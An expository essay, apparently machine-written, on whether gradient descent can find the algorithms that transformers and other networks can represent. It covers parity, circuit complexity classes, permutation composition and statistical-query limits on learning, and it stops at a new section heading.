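# Can gradient descent find the algorithms a neural network is able to represent?

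## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training searches for weights that make the function perform a given task. The search can fail even when suitable weights exist. The standard example is parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s in a string of bits is odd. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, studied this task in transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it gives the right answer for strings of any length. They also trained transformers with the same number of layers in the usual way, under many settings, and none of them learned the task.

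A function is *representable* by a network if some setting of the weights computes it, whether or not training can reach that setting. It is *learnable* if training from a stated starting point, on stated data and within a stated budget, reaches weights that compute it. The definition has to include the starting point because anyone who knows the target function and may choose the initial weights can begin at the solution, as Abbe and Sandon (2020) point out in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*. Theorists have done much more work on representation than on learning, according to Barcelo, Chiang and colleagues in *Theory of Neural Language Models*, the report of a July 2025 seminar. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* that transformers consistently fail to learn certain simple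 functions that they can provably represent.

### Three sources of error

Suppose that a network's accuracy will not rise. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, list the possible reasons: the network may overfit its training examples, the search may get lost on rugged terrain, or no setting of the weights may do the job at all. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, gave these possibilities a precise form. Write $E(f)$ for the average error of a function $f$ on new examples. Let $f^*$ be the best function there is, $f^*_F$ the best one that the network can represent, $f_n$ the representable function with the lowest error on the $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ the function that training actually returns. Then, averaged over the random choice of training examples,

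$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*) = [E(f^*_F)-E(f^*)] + [E(f_n)-E(f^*_F)] + [E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)].$$

The first bracket is the approximation error, which is large when no good weights exist. The second is the estimation error, which comes from having too little data. The last is the optimisation error, which arises when good weights exist and there is enough data to identify them, but training doesn't find them.

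Whether gradient descent can find what a network can represent is a question about optimisation error, the error that arises when training doesn't find the best weights. The other two sources of error, the limits on what a network can represent and on how many examples it learns from, are fairly well understood. Abbe and Sandon note that networks of polynomial size (size that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length) can express anything a computer can calculate in polynomial time, and that the number of examples they need also grows only polynomially with their size. But finding the weights that best fit the data is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method for it is known or expected.

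In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) ran experiments in which the errors differed within a single transformer. The label was the parity of nine bits hidden among eighteen, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Training examples | Update steps | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 10,000 | 0.993 | 0.537 |
| 80,000 | 10,000 | 0.506 | 0.501 |
| Fresh ones at every step | 10,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
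| 80,000 | 100,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With 2,400 examples, the network fitted its training data but learned nothing that carried over to new examples, which is estimation error. With fresh examples at every step, it still did no better than chance, and a shortage of data cannot explain that. The last row rules out approximation error, because the same network reaches perfect weights with ten times as many steps. The failures in the two middle rows are therefore optimisation failures, though mild ones that more training can fix. Other failures in the literature are harder to fix.

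The decomposition needs some care with large networks because Bottou and Bousquet assumed, for simplicity, that the best fit to the training data is unique. In a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training data perfectly, some by memorising it and some by computing the rule. The course of training determines which of these settings gradient descent reaches, so a theory of what gradient descent finds has to explain this as well.

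### Gradient descent, recurrent networks and transformers

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, begins with random weights and improves them in small steps. At each step it takes one training example, or a small random batch, and measures the loss, a number that says how wrong the network's output is. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

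$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $\ell$ for the loss on the current examples and $\eta$ for the step size. Full gradient descent differs only in that it averages the gradient over the whole training set before each step. Either way the gradient carries information about tiny changes to the current weights and about nothing further away. Many experiments use Adam, a variant that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. Paren chose it over plain SGD because SGD is very sensitive to the step size and has a poor record on parity, so a failure would have been hard to interpret.

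A recurrent network goes through a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a running summary, the state. Its update has the form

$$h_{i+1} = \sigma(A h_i + B x_i),$$

with $h_i$ the state, $x_i$ the current symbol, $A$ and $B$ matrices of weights and $\sigma$ a fixed nonlinear function. For parity the state needs to hold a single bit, which flips whenever a 1 arrives. Recurrent networks do learn this easily, and they remain correct on longer strings, as Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, note in drawing the contrast with transformers.

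A transformer has no running state and processes all positions at once. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the standard version. The network turns each symbol into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds another vector that encodes the symbol's position. Each layer then has two parts. In the attention part, each position computes a score for every position, including itself, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. The vector at every position is multiplied by a matrix of weights, and the position receives the average of the results, weighted by its shares. In the other part, a small network, identical at every position, transforms each vector separately. The layer adds each part's output to that part's input. In language models, a position averages only over itself and earlier positions.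 Most transformers also rescale the vectors to a standard size, an operation called layer normalisation, and several results about parity depend on it.

Attention is a weighted average, which suits some tasks better than others. If it weights every bit of the string 11010 equally, it returns 3/5, the fraction of 1s, and comparing that with 1/2 tells us whether 1s are in the majority. Kozachinskiy and colleagues show that one layer is enough to compute majority at every length. Parity, which is whether the number of 1s is odd or even, must be computed from the same fraction, but the neighbouring values 2/5 and 4/5 correspond to the opposite answer. In a string of a thousand bits, neighbouring fractions differ by only 1/1000.

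A transformer can also write intermediate symbols before it answers, which is called chain of thought or a scratchpad. Each new symbol joins the input, and the whole network runs again. For 11010, a useful chain would be the parity after each bit: 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one input bit, and the last entry is the answer. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gain as added depth. A longer input makes a transformer's computation wider but never deeper, whereas a chain of $T$ symbols passes information through the network $T$ times in succession.

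### Circuits

This notion of depth comes from the theory of Boolean circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of gates that takes bits as input. Each gate computes a simple function of its inputs, such as AND, OR or NOT, and the final gate gives the output. The *size* of a circuit is its number of gates, and its *depth* is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Since each circuit handles only one input length, theorists study families with one circuit for every length $n$ and ask how size and depth grow with $n$. In the three classes below, size can grow at most polynomially.

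AC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve, where an AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. Checking whether a string contains at least one 1 is in AC0, because a single OR gate can do it. Majority and parity are not in AC0.

TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1, so computing majority is trivial. Parity takes a little more. Chiang and Cholak describe a network from 1986 that computes it with the same depth for any $n$. The first layer checks whether the number of 1s is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to $n$. For 11010 the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The next layer adds the outputs in odd positions and subtracts those in even positions, which gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the number of 1s is odd.

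NC1 drops the majority gates and limits every gate to two inputs, but lets the depth grow in proportion to the logarithm of $n$. The most important example here is composing a long list of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects. A circuit can combine neighbours in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, so 1,024 permutations take ten rounds, but nobody knows how to do it in constant depth.

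AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, and TC0 lies inside NC1. Barcelo and colleagues note that it is unknown whether TC0 and NC1 differ. Most researchers believe they do, and claims that certain networks cannot compose permutations often rest on that belief.

### The tasks

A few tasks recur throughout this literature. The last column of the table gives the smallest of the three classes that is known to contain each task.

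| Task | Question | Example | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | What is the first bit? | 11010 gives 1 | AC0 |
| INDEX | What is the symbol at a given position? | 11010, position 3, gives 0 | AC0 |
| Sparse parity | Is the number of 1s odd among $k$ hidden positions, with $k$ fixed? | 11010 with positions 1, 3 and 4 gives 0 | AC0 |
| MAJORITY | Are more than half of the bits 1? | 11010 gives 1 | TC0 |
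| PARITY | Is the number of 1s odd? | 11010 gives 1 | TC0 |
| Composition in S5 | Where do five objects end up after a list of permutations? | ABCDE, swap places 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, gives BCADE | NC1 |
| Graph connectivity | Does a path join two given points? | With links a–b, b–c and d–e, a reaches c but not e | None of the three |

PARITY and MAJORITY agree on 11010, but they respond differently to changes in it. Flip any one of the five bits and the parity changes. The majority changes only if the flipped bit is one of the three 1s. The *sensitivity* of a function at an input is the number of such single-bit changes that alter the output, so here it is 5 for PARITY and 3 for MAJORITY. Averaged over all 32 strings of five bits it is still 5 for PARITY but 1.875 for MAJORITY, because strings such as 11110 have a majority that no single flip can overturn. For FIRST it is always 1. With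 longer strings the difference widens: average sensitivity equals $n$ for PARITY and grows only like the square root of $n$ for MAJORITY. (Some papers define parity the other way round, with 1 for an even count. Nothing depends on it.)

Sparse parity is easy to compute but can still be hard to learn, because the learner has to discover which bits determine the label. In a typical set-up, from *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), the label depends on three fixed bits out of forty, so there are 9,880 possible triples. Paren's nine bits out of eighteen give 48,620 possible sets.

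Composing a list of permutations from S5, the set of all 120 permutations of five objects, is the main test of state tracking, which means computing the current state after a sequence of updates. The order of the permutations matters, so a count is not enough, as it is for parity. Reversing the two swaps in the table, for example, gives CABDE. The task also contains a parity problem. Every permutation is either even or odd, according to the number of swaps needed to produce it, and the composition is odd exactly when the list contains an odd number of odd permutations. He and colleagues trained small transformers to give the composition without a chain of thought. On long lists, some runs learned only whether the result was even or odd, and the others did not learn even that.

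### Three questions to keep apart

A proof can settle whether a network is able to represent an algorithm. It either gives explicit weights that implement the algorithm or shows that no such weights exist, and it holds only under its assumptions about the network.

Whether training finds a solution that works on data like the training data depends on the data, the starting point and the budget, and is known mostly from experiments. A trained network can do much more than memorize its examples. With sixteen bits, eight of them hidden, Paren's transformer learned from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible strings, and was also right on new ones. But you can't tell from good scores on familiar data how a network gets its answers. It may have an *algorithmic solution*, weights that carry out a procedure correct on all inputs of the task, or a *shortcut*, a computation that gives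 right answers on the training distribution without being correct in general.

None of the three errors measures whether the solution works at every input length, because all of them refer to one fixed distribution of examples, and any training set has a longest string. A transformer can fail on longer strings even for FIRST, which Chiang and Cholak found much easier to train than parity. Transformers that had trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing on strings of length 1,000. Chiang and Cholak's explanation is that training on short strings gives the first symbol a large enough share of the attention for ten positions, but over a thousand positions that share is diluted until it is too small to outweigh the rest.

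## What circuit complexity says a transformer can and cannot represent

A transformer that fails on long strings may have the wrong weights. To prove that no weights would work, theorists compare transformers with circuits. If small circuits of constant depth can compute everything a transformer can, then a problem too hard for those circuits is also too hard for the transformer, however it is trained.

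### Turning a transformer into a circuit

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that transformers can compute only functions in TC0, the class computed by constant-depth circuits with majority gates. Their theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed and that, for inputs of length $n$, every number inside the network has on the order of $\log n$ bits. Precision matters because attention spread evenly over $n$ positions gives each one a weight of $1/n$. With a fixed number of bits, this weight rounds to zero once $n$ is large enough, but on the order of $\log n$ bits can store it. Unlimited precision would make transformers much more powerful, but Kolaitis and Sengupta note that most researchers consider it unrealistic.

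The proof builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins the circuits together. Most operations, such as computing one attention score, taking its exponential, or running the small network at one position, involve only a few stored numbers. Their inputs have on the order of $\log n$ bits in total, so the number of possible inputs grows only polynomially with $n$. For example, two ten-bit numbers have $2^{20}$ possible combinations, about a million, which is $n^2$ for $n = 1000$. A circuit can therefore hold a complete lookup table, using one AND gate to detect each combination and OR gates to collect the answers.

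Majority gates can compute the sums over all $n$ positions that attention needs, whereas a lookup table would need exponentially many entries. The sum of $n$ such numbers has only polynomially many possible values. For each possible value $t$, one gate tests whether the sum is at least $t$, and the largest $t$ that passes is the sum. (A bit that stands for 8 goes into the gate eight times, and constant inputs shift the gate's threshold from half the inputs to $t$.) The circuit for parity described earlier counts 1s in the same way. Each layer adds constant depth, so the circuit for a fixed number of layers also has constant depth.

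The circuits for different lengths also have to be related. Otherwise, a family of circuits could have an unrelated design at every length and even encode answers that no computer program can calculate. A family is *uniform* if one simple program describes all its members. The latest version of the theorem, which David Chiang proved in 2025, meets a very strict standard of uniformity, as Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) note in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*.

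TC0 is an upper limit on what a transformer can compute, and a particular transformer may be able to compute much less. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a partial converse from 2024, which states that transformers with logarithmic precision can compute everything in TC0 if the length of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the input.

### Attention to a single position

Much of the early theory replaced softmax with *hard attention*, in which a position copies information only from the position with the highest score. Because hard attention doesn't average, a circuit can simulate it without majority gates. To find the highest score, the circuit compares every pair of scores, then uses an AND gate for each position to check whether that position's score was higher in all its comparisons. Yiding Hao, Dana Angluin and Robert Frank used this idea in 2022 to show that hard-attention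 transformers can compute only functions in AC0, the class without majority gates.

Their result holds at any precision. A vector in the first layer depends only on the symbol at its own position, the one symbol it attended to, and the positions of both. A vector in the second layer depends on at most four symbols and their positions, and so on. More attention heads raise these numbers, but they stay constant as the input grows. After a fixed number of layers, each vector still has only polynomially many possible values, so a label of $O(\log n)$ bits can replace it.

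In the 1980s, Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser and, independently, Miklós Ajtai proved that parity is not in AC0. Hard-attention transformers therefore cannot compute it for every input length. Michael Hahn had already proved this directly in 2020. He showed that a small fraction of the input bits can be fixed so that the network's attention goes to them. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, whereas parity depends on all of them.

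| Attention | Bits per number | Upper limit | Parity ruled out? | Majority ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies from one position | Any number | AC0 | Yes | Yes |
| Averages over positions | Fixed | AC0 | Yes | Yes |
| Averages over positions | Proportional to $\log n$ | TC0 | No | No |

Taken literally, the middle row describes every real transformer, since computers store numbers with 16 or 32 bits. But 32 bits are more than enough to represent a share of 1/1000, so the last row is the better model at ordinary input lengths.

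### Majority and parity by hand

The last row leaves room for majority and parity, and explicit weights show that a transformer can compute both.

Majority takes one layer. Put an extra symbol in front of the input, as many transformers do, and read the answer there. Set the matrices that produce the attention scores to zero, so that every score is 0 and softmax gives each of the $n+1$ positions the same share. Let each 1 contribute the value 1, each 0 the value −1, and the extra symbol −1/2. If the string contains $k$ 1s, the average is

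$$\frac{2k-n-\tfrac12}{n+1},$$

which is positive exactly when more than half of the bits are 1. For 11010 it is 1/12. For 1010, which is a tie, it is −1/10. The output unit only has to check the sign.

Chiang and Cholak's transformer computes parity with two layers. The first counts the 1s and marks the position whose number equals the count, and the second checks whether that position is odd or even. Positions are numbered from 0, which holds the extra symbol, to $n$, so there are $N=n+1$ in total. The vector at position $i$ contains $i/N$ and an entry that is 1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

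In the first layer, uniform attention gives every position the averages $k/N$ and $1/N$. The small network at position $i$ then computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i-1}{N}\right)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i}{N}\right)+\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{k-i+1}{N}\right),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is $1/N$ at position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. In 11010 there are three 1s, so position 3 receives the mark, with the value 1/6.

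The second layer has two attention heads, which are separate attention computations that run side by side. The odd head gives odd positions a score of 1 and even positions a score of −1, and the even head does the reverse. Each head averages the marks, and the layer subtracts the even head's average from the odd head's. For 11010, the odd head gives position 3 about 0.294 of its attention and the even head gives it about 0.040. The difference, multiplied by 1/6, is 0.042, which is positive, so the number of 1s is odd.

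The number has the right sign at every length, but it shrinks like $1/n^2$. If the network turns it into a probability in the usual way, the correct answer gets a probability of 0.51 for 11010 and about 0.5000004 for a string of 999 bits. Other weights would not help much, because Hahn also proved in 2020 that in a softmax transformer without layer normalisation, changing one input bit changes the output by at most a constant divided by $n$. Changing one bit always reverses the parity, so the outputs for the two parities must move closer together as strings get longer.

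Layer normalisation removes this difficulty by subtracting the mean of a vector's entries and dividing the result by their standard deviation. Chiang and Cholak store each quantity together with its negative, so that the mean is zero. If the last layer cancels everything except the answer $a$ and its negative $-a$, the standard deviation is proportional to the size of $a$. After division, 0.042 and 0.0000015 become the same positive number, and a large output weight can then bring the probability as close to 1 as desired. The construction requires dividing by the exact standard deviation. Standard software adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which would make the answer shrink again on long strings. Magnifying such small values also makes the output very sensitive to small changes in the weights.

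Ordinary feedforward networks can also compute parity efficiently. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks*, a paper from November 2026, proves that three layers of smooth neurons are enough, with a number of connections proportional to $n$. Threshold gates, which output only 0 or 1, need more connections than that at any constant depth.

### Composing permutations

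Composing permutations of five objects is harder. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that this problem is *complete* for NC1, which means that it is in NC1 and every other problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a problem of this kind. *Self-Conditioning Enables Deep Sequential Reasoning in Flow Matching* (2026) uses his result to show that a visual puzzle is equally hard. Five lines repeatedly change places across a picture, and the task is to colour each line according to where it started.

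Barrington's proof turns a circuit into a list of instructions. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one of two permutations to a fixed set of objects, depending on the bit's value. The whole list leaves the objects in place if the circuit outputs 0 and rearranges them in a known way if it outputs 1.

The central step is the AND gate. Suppose one list performs a permutation σ when condition A holds and does nothing otherwise, and another does the same with τ for condition B. The gate runs the first list, then the second, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. If A is false, τ and its reversal cancel, and if B is false, σ and its reversal cancel. If both are true, the four moves may not cancel, because the order of permutations matters. For example, let σ move the object in place 1 to place 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1, and let τ move 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to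 2 and 2 to 1. The four moves then turn ABCDE into DCAEB.

DCAEB is again the result of a single cycle through all five places, so after relabelling, the combined list can serve as the σ or τ of the next gate. A NOT gate needs only one extra permutation, which we can merge into the last instruction. AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit. Each level makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$ gives a list of at most $n^{2c}$ instructions, which is polynomial in $n$.

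The proof does not work for parity, because two flips have the same effect in either order, so the four moves always cancel. With three or four objects, the moves do not always cancel at first, but after a few levels everything does. Mathematicians call such systems *solvable*. Liu and colleagues showed in 2023 that constant-depth shortcuts exist for them, according to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026).

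A transformer that composed permutations of five objects at every length would therefore put all of NC1 inside TC0. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can compose them at every length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sets out what softmax transformers can track at each level of precision. With a fixed number of bits, they can track exactly the systems that never return to a state after leaving it. With precision fixed everywhere except inside attention, they can track more systems, but none that involve counting in cycles, as parity does. With logarithmic precision, they can track only solvable systems, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ, and nobody knows whether they can track all of those.

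More depth removes the limit. In the first layer, each position attends to the one before it and composes the permutation there with its own. The distance doubles with each layer, so after three layers the eighth position holds the composition of all eight permutations. The small network at each position only needs a table of the 14,400 possible pairs of permutations. In 2025 Merrill and Sabharwal proved that depth proportional to $\log n$ is enough to track any system with finitely many states and to decide graph connectivity.

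In this scheme, twelve layers can handle 4,096 permutations and twenty can handle about a million, so the conjectured limit on fixed-depth transformers does not explain why a twelve-layer network fails to learn lists of fifty permutations.

### Whether TC0 and NC1 differ

The limit on hard attention follows from the theorem that parity lies outside AC0, but the limit on composing permutations depends on an unproven conjecture. As Kolaitis and Sengupta pointed out in August 2026, no one has proved even that some problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC0.

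AI systems have since settled many old questions in this field. Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, describes OpenAI's 6 October release of 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems. The complexity results he highlights do not include a separation of TC0 from NC1. In late November Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers. The result does not imply the corresponding separation for circuits that work on bits (Fortnow, *VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity blog, 2026).

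Papers posted in November 2026 on state tracking still treat TC0 ≠ NC1 as an assumption, so whether the two classes differ appears to remain open in early December. Proving that they differ requires showing that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomially many majority gates at every constant depth. Known methods are far from showing this. For depth three, the best lower bound that *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* cites is about $n^{1.5}$ gates.

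Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic's AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain search problems are, on which many other results depended. If TC0 turned out to equal NC1, the main theoretical reason for thinking that transformers cannot compose permutations would disappear, but the trained networks that fail at the task would still fail.

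### Where the theorems mispredict training

Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the results of training small ones. Majority and parity should both be out of reach if the boundary is AC0, and both within reach if it is TC0. But transformers learn majority and remain correct on longer strings, while those trained on parity do not even fit their training data.

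BAPO, a theory based on communication, misclassifies both parity and majority. It classifies a task as easy if only a small, fixed amount of information has to pass from the first part of the input to the rest. It therefore classifies parity as easy, because a single bit is enough, and majority as hard, because it requires passing a count that needs more bits as the input grows.

Altabaa and colleagues found that, across the seven theories, predictions of failure were right much more often than predictions of success. Proofs that a task is possible usually rest on weights designed by hand, which training is not guaranteed to find. Some theories give only an upper limit on what a transformer can represent, so a task classed as easy under them is one that has not been proven impossible.

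Modelling transformers as AC0 circuits correctly predicts that they will fail at parity, but the explanation it gives, that no suitable weights exist, is wrong for softmax transformers. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is optimisation, because the transformers fail to fit the training data.

Part of the mismatch arises because the theorems are asymptotic. They describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit, while any experiment has a longest string. A large enough lookup table can represent any function on strings of at most forty bits, including parity.

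The theorems are also about the worst case. A circuit fails to compute a function if it gives even one wrong answer at any input length, so they may not rule out a network that is right 99 per cent of the time. For permutations, much less remains possible, because He and colleagues show that random lists are hard as well, under a version of the same conjecture. One can disguise any list as a random one by following the first permutation with a random permutation, undoing that permutation just before the second, following the second with a new random permutation, and so on. The disguised list looks completely random, and undoing the last random permutation at the end recovers the original answer. If a circuit were right on most random lists, one could use it to solve every list by trying several disguises and taking the most common answer.

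In 2021 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav introduced RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Later tools compile such programs into weights. In C-RASP, a variant based on counting, the instruction "count the earlier positions where this condition holds" becomes an attention head with all its scores set to zero, as in the majority construction. Each compiled program proves that some transformer can carry out the algorithm, but it doesn't show that training would find one.

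Peter Shaw and colleagues extended the approach in 2024 with ALTA, a language and compiler that also allow loops, in which the same layer runs repeatedly. They wrote programs for parity and addition that work on inputs of any length and compiled them into weights. In some cases, ordinary training on examples did not produce the compiled algorithm's behaviour, and they also tried training the network on the program's individual steps instead.

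## When the gradient says nothing about the target function

Even when a network can represent the target, the gradient may hardly depend on what the target is. Parity over a hidden set of positions is the clearest example. Write each bit as a sign, with −1 for a 1 and +1 for a 0. The parity of a set $S$ of positions then becomes a product,

$$\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i,$$

which equals −1 when the number of 1s in those positions is odd.

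The parity of positions 1, 3 and 4 agrees with the parity of positions 1 and 2 on exactly half of all inputs. The two agree when their product is +1. In that product, $x_1$ occurs twice and cancels, which leaves the parity of positions 2, 3 and 4, and this is +1 for half of all strings and −1 for the other half. The same is true of any two different sets, since at least one position belongs to only one of them and doesn't cancel. A network that computes the parity of nine of the ten hidden positions is therefore right half the time, no better than guessing.

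### The gradient calculation

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, worked out what this does to the gradient. Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$, let $h$ be the target, and let the loss be half the squared error, averaged over all inputs. Its gradient is

$$\nabla F_h(w)=E[p_w(x)\,g(x)]-E[h(x)\,g(x)],$$

where $g(x)$ gives the rate at which the output on $x$ changes with each weight. The term $E[p_w(x)g(x)]$ is the same for every target, so any information about the target has to come from $E[h(x)g(x)]$. For a single weight $j$, that is the correlation between the target and the function $g_j$.

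Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so they behave like perpendicular axes in a space of functions. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared components of $g_j$ along these axes add up to no more than its squared length:

$$\sum_{h\in H}\big(E[h(x)g_j(x)]\big)^2\le E[g_j(x)^2],$$

where $H$ is the set of candidate targets. So $g_j$ can correlate strongly with a few parities, but not with many. Averaging over the candidates and adding up all the weights gives

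$$\frac1{|H|}\sum_{h\in H}\big\|E[h(x)g(x)]\big\|^2\le\frac{G^2}{|H|},\qquad G^2=E\|g(x)\|^2.$$

There are $2^d$ parities on $d$ bits. With $d=30$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has a root-mean-square length of at most $G/32{,}768$. The calculation depends only on the size of the network's derivatives, so making the network deeper or wider does not remove this obstacle. A similar bound holds for common classification losses.

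Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also trained networks with one hidden layer of $10d$ neurons, enough to represent every parity on $d$ bits. Learning became harder as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time. They failed because the gradient points in nearly the same direction whichever parity is the target, not because the search got stuck in a poor local minimum.

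The examples contain enough information to identify the hidden set. Each one gives a linear equation modulo 2. For instance, if 11010 has an odd label, the hidden set contains an odd number of the positions 1, 2 and 4. Slightly more than $d$ random examples usually give enough equations to solve for the set by Gaussian elimination.

### Statistical queries

A learner with exact averages could amplify even a faint signal, so proofs of impossibility assume some error in the gradient. In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced *statistical-query* learners, which learn from averages over the data instead of individual examples. Such a learner chooses a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average to within a fixed tolerance. A gradient is a collection of such averages. Kearns proved that a statistical-query learner needs exponentially many queries to learn parities, unless the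 tolerance is exponentially small.

His proof lets an adversary choose the errors, whereas errors in real training come from rounding and sampling. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, point out that a 2023 theorem on learning parity from approximate gradients also holds only for certain adversarial errors, although its original statement is broader. Their own theorem, for models trained without intermediate steps, also assumes adversarial errors, but it applies to the average over a finite training set rather than over all possible inputs.

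### Cross-predictability

Abbe and Sandon replaced the adversary with random noise, and they asked about a typical target instead of the hardest one. Draw two targets $F$ and $F'$ independently from the distribution of possible targets. The *cross-predictability* is their average squared correlation,

$$\mathrm{CP}=E_{F,F'}\Big[\big(E_X[F(X)F'(X)]\big)^2\Big].$$

If every parity in a set of candidates is equally likely, the cross-predictability is 1 divided by the number of candidates, because the correlation is 1 if the two draws coincide and 0 otherwise. For a random parity on 10 of 50 bits, it is about 1 in 10 billion. The last column of the table gives the square root of the cross-predictability, which limits how strongly a fixed function of unit size can correlate with the target in a typical case.

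| Target | Number of candidates | Cross-predictability | Typical correlation, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 3 of 40 bits | 9,880 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Parity of 9 of 18 bits | 48,620 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |
| Parity of 10 of 50 bits | 10,272,278,170 | $10^{-10}$ | 0.00001 |
| Parity of any subset of 50 bits | $2^{50}$ | $9\times10^{-16}$ | 0.00000003 |
| Parity of all 50 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Paren's transformer eventually learned the parity of 9 bits out of 18, where the correlation is small but not negligible. For the parity of 10 bits out of 50, the correlation is about 460 times smaller.

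Averaging over targets can change whether a class counts as hard. Abbe and Sandon describe a class containing the $2^n$ parities on $n$ bits and about $2^{n^2}$ functions that nearly always equal the first bit. The class counts as hard for statistical queries because the parities are so many uncorrelated functions. But a function drawn at random from the class almost certainly belongs to the second group, which is easy to learn, so the cross-predictability is close to 1.

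### The error bound for noisy gradient descent

Suppose that training adds random Gaussian noise to every weight at every step. Abbe and Sandon prove that the final network's chance of giving the right label is at most

$$\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1m+\mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $m$ is the number of fresh examples averaged at each step. More noise lowers the ceiling because it hides the small part of the gradient that depends on the target. Smaller batches raise the ceiling because an average over a few examples varies a lot with their labels.

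The factor $J$, called the junk flow, measures how far gradient steps would carry the weights if all the labels were random. It is the sum, over all steps of training on random labels, of the step size times the length of the average gradient. $J$ depends on the network, its starting weights and the number of steps, but not on the target. If no derivative can exceed $A$, then $J$ is at most $\gamma TA\sqrt{N}$ for $T$ steps of size $\gamma$ on a network with $N$ weights.

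The proof compares two training runs from the same starting weights, one with true labels and one with random labels. At each step, their gradients differ so little that noise almost hides the difference. The remaining differences add up over the steps, but if their total is small, the two runs produce nearly the same distribution of final weights. Random labels contain no information about the target function, so the run with true labels can hardly do better than guessing.

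For the parity of 10 of 50 bits, with the gradient averaged over all inputs, the fourth root of the cross-predictability is about 0.003. If $J/\sigma$ is 10, the accuracy cannot exceed 0.53. If $J/\sigma$ is 1,000, the bound is above 1 and no longer limits the accuracy. A sharper bound for parities uses a square root in place of the fourth root, and it still limits the accuracy to about 0.51 when $J/\sigma$ is 1,000.

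With batches of 256, however, $1/m$ is much larger than the cross-predictability, and the ceiling becomes $1/2+J/(4\sigma)$. This rules out a perfect score only if $J<2\sigma$, which would take an enormous amount of noise. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect ordinary small-batch training to fail.

When every subset of $n$ positions is a candidate, a network of polynomial size cannot reach an accuracy of $1/2+2^{-n/10}$ in fewer than $2^{n/10}$ steps of full gradient descent, if $n$ is large enough. The noise can have a variance of only $2^{-n/10}$. Gaussian elimination could round away that much noise in the labels. For 300 bits the theorem covers about a billion steps, but for 50 bits it would cover only 32.

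Abbe and Sandon explain why each condition is necessary. A network of unlimited size could contain a separate section for every possible target. With unlimited time, the weights might reach a solution by chance. Huge steps or huge derivatives could magnify the faint signal. Without noise, so could a starting point balanced so carefully that the slightest push has a large effect.

Parity is one of several problems with low cross-predictability. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2018) gives the example of a form of addition in which the learner does not know which symbol stands for which digit and sees only one digit of the proposed sum. Every assignment of digits to symbols gives a different target, and these targets have little correlation with one another. The paper suggests that photographs are probably different. The objects in a picture correlate with whether it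 was taken outdoors, and that correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue. A random network is likely to have some correlation with the colour of a pixel, which gives gradient descent an initial signal to follow.

### A network that uses SGD as its memory

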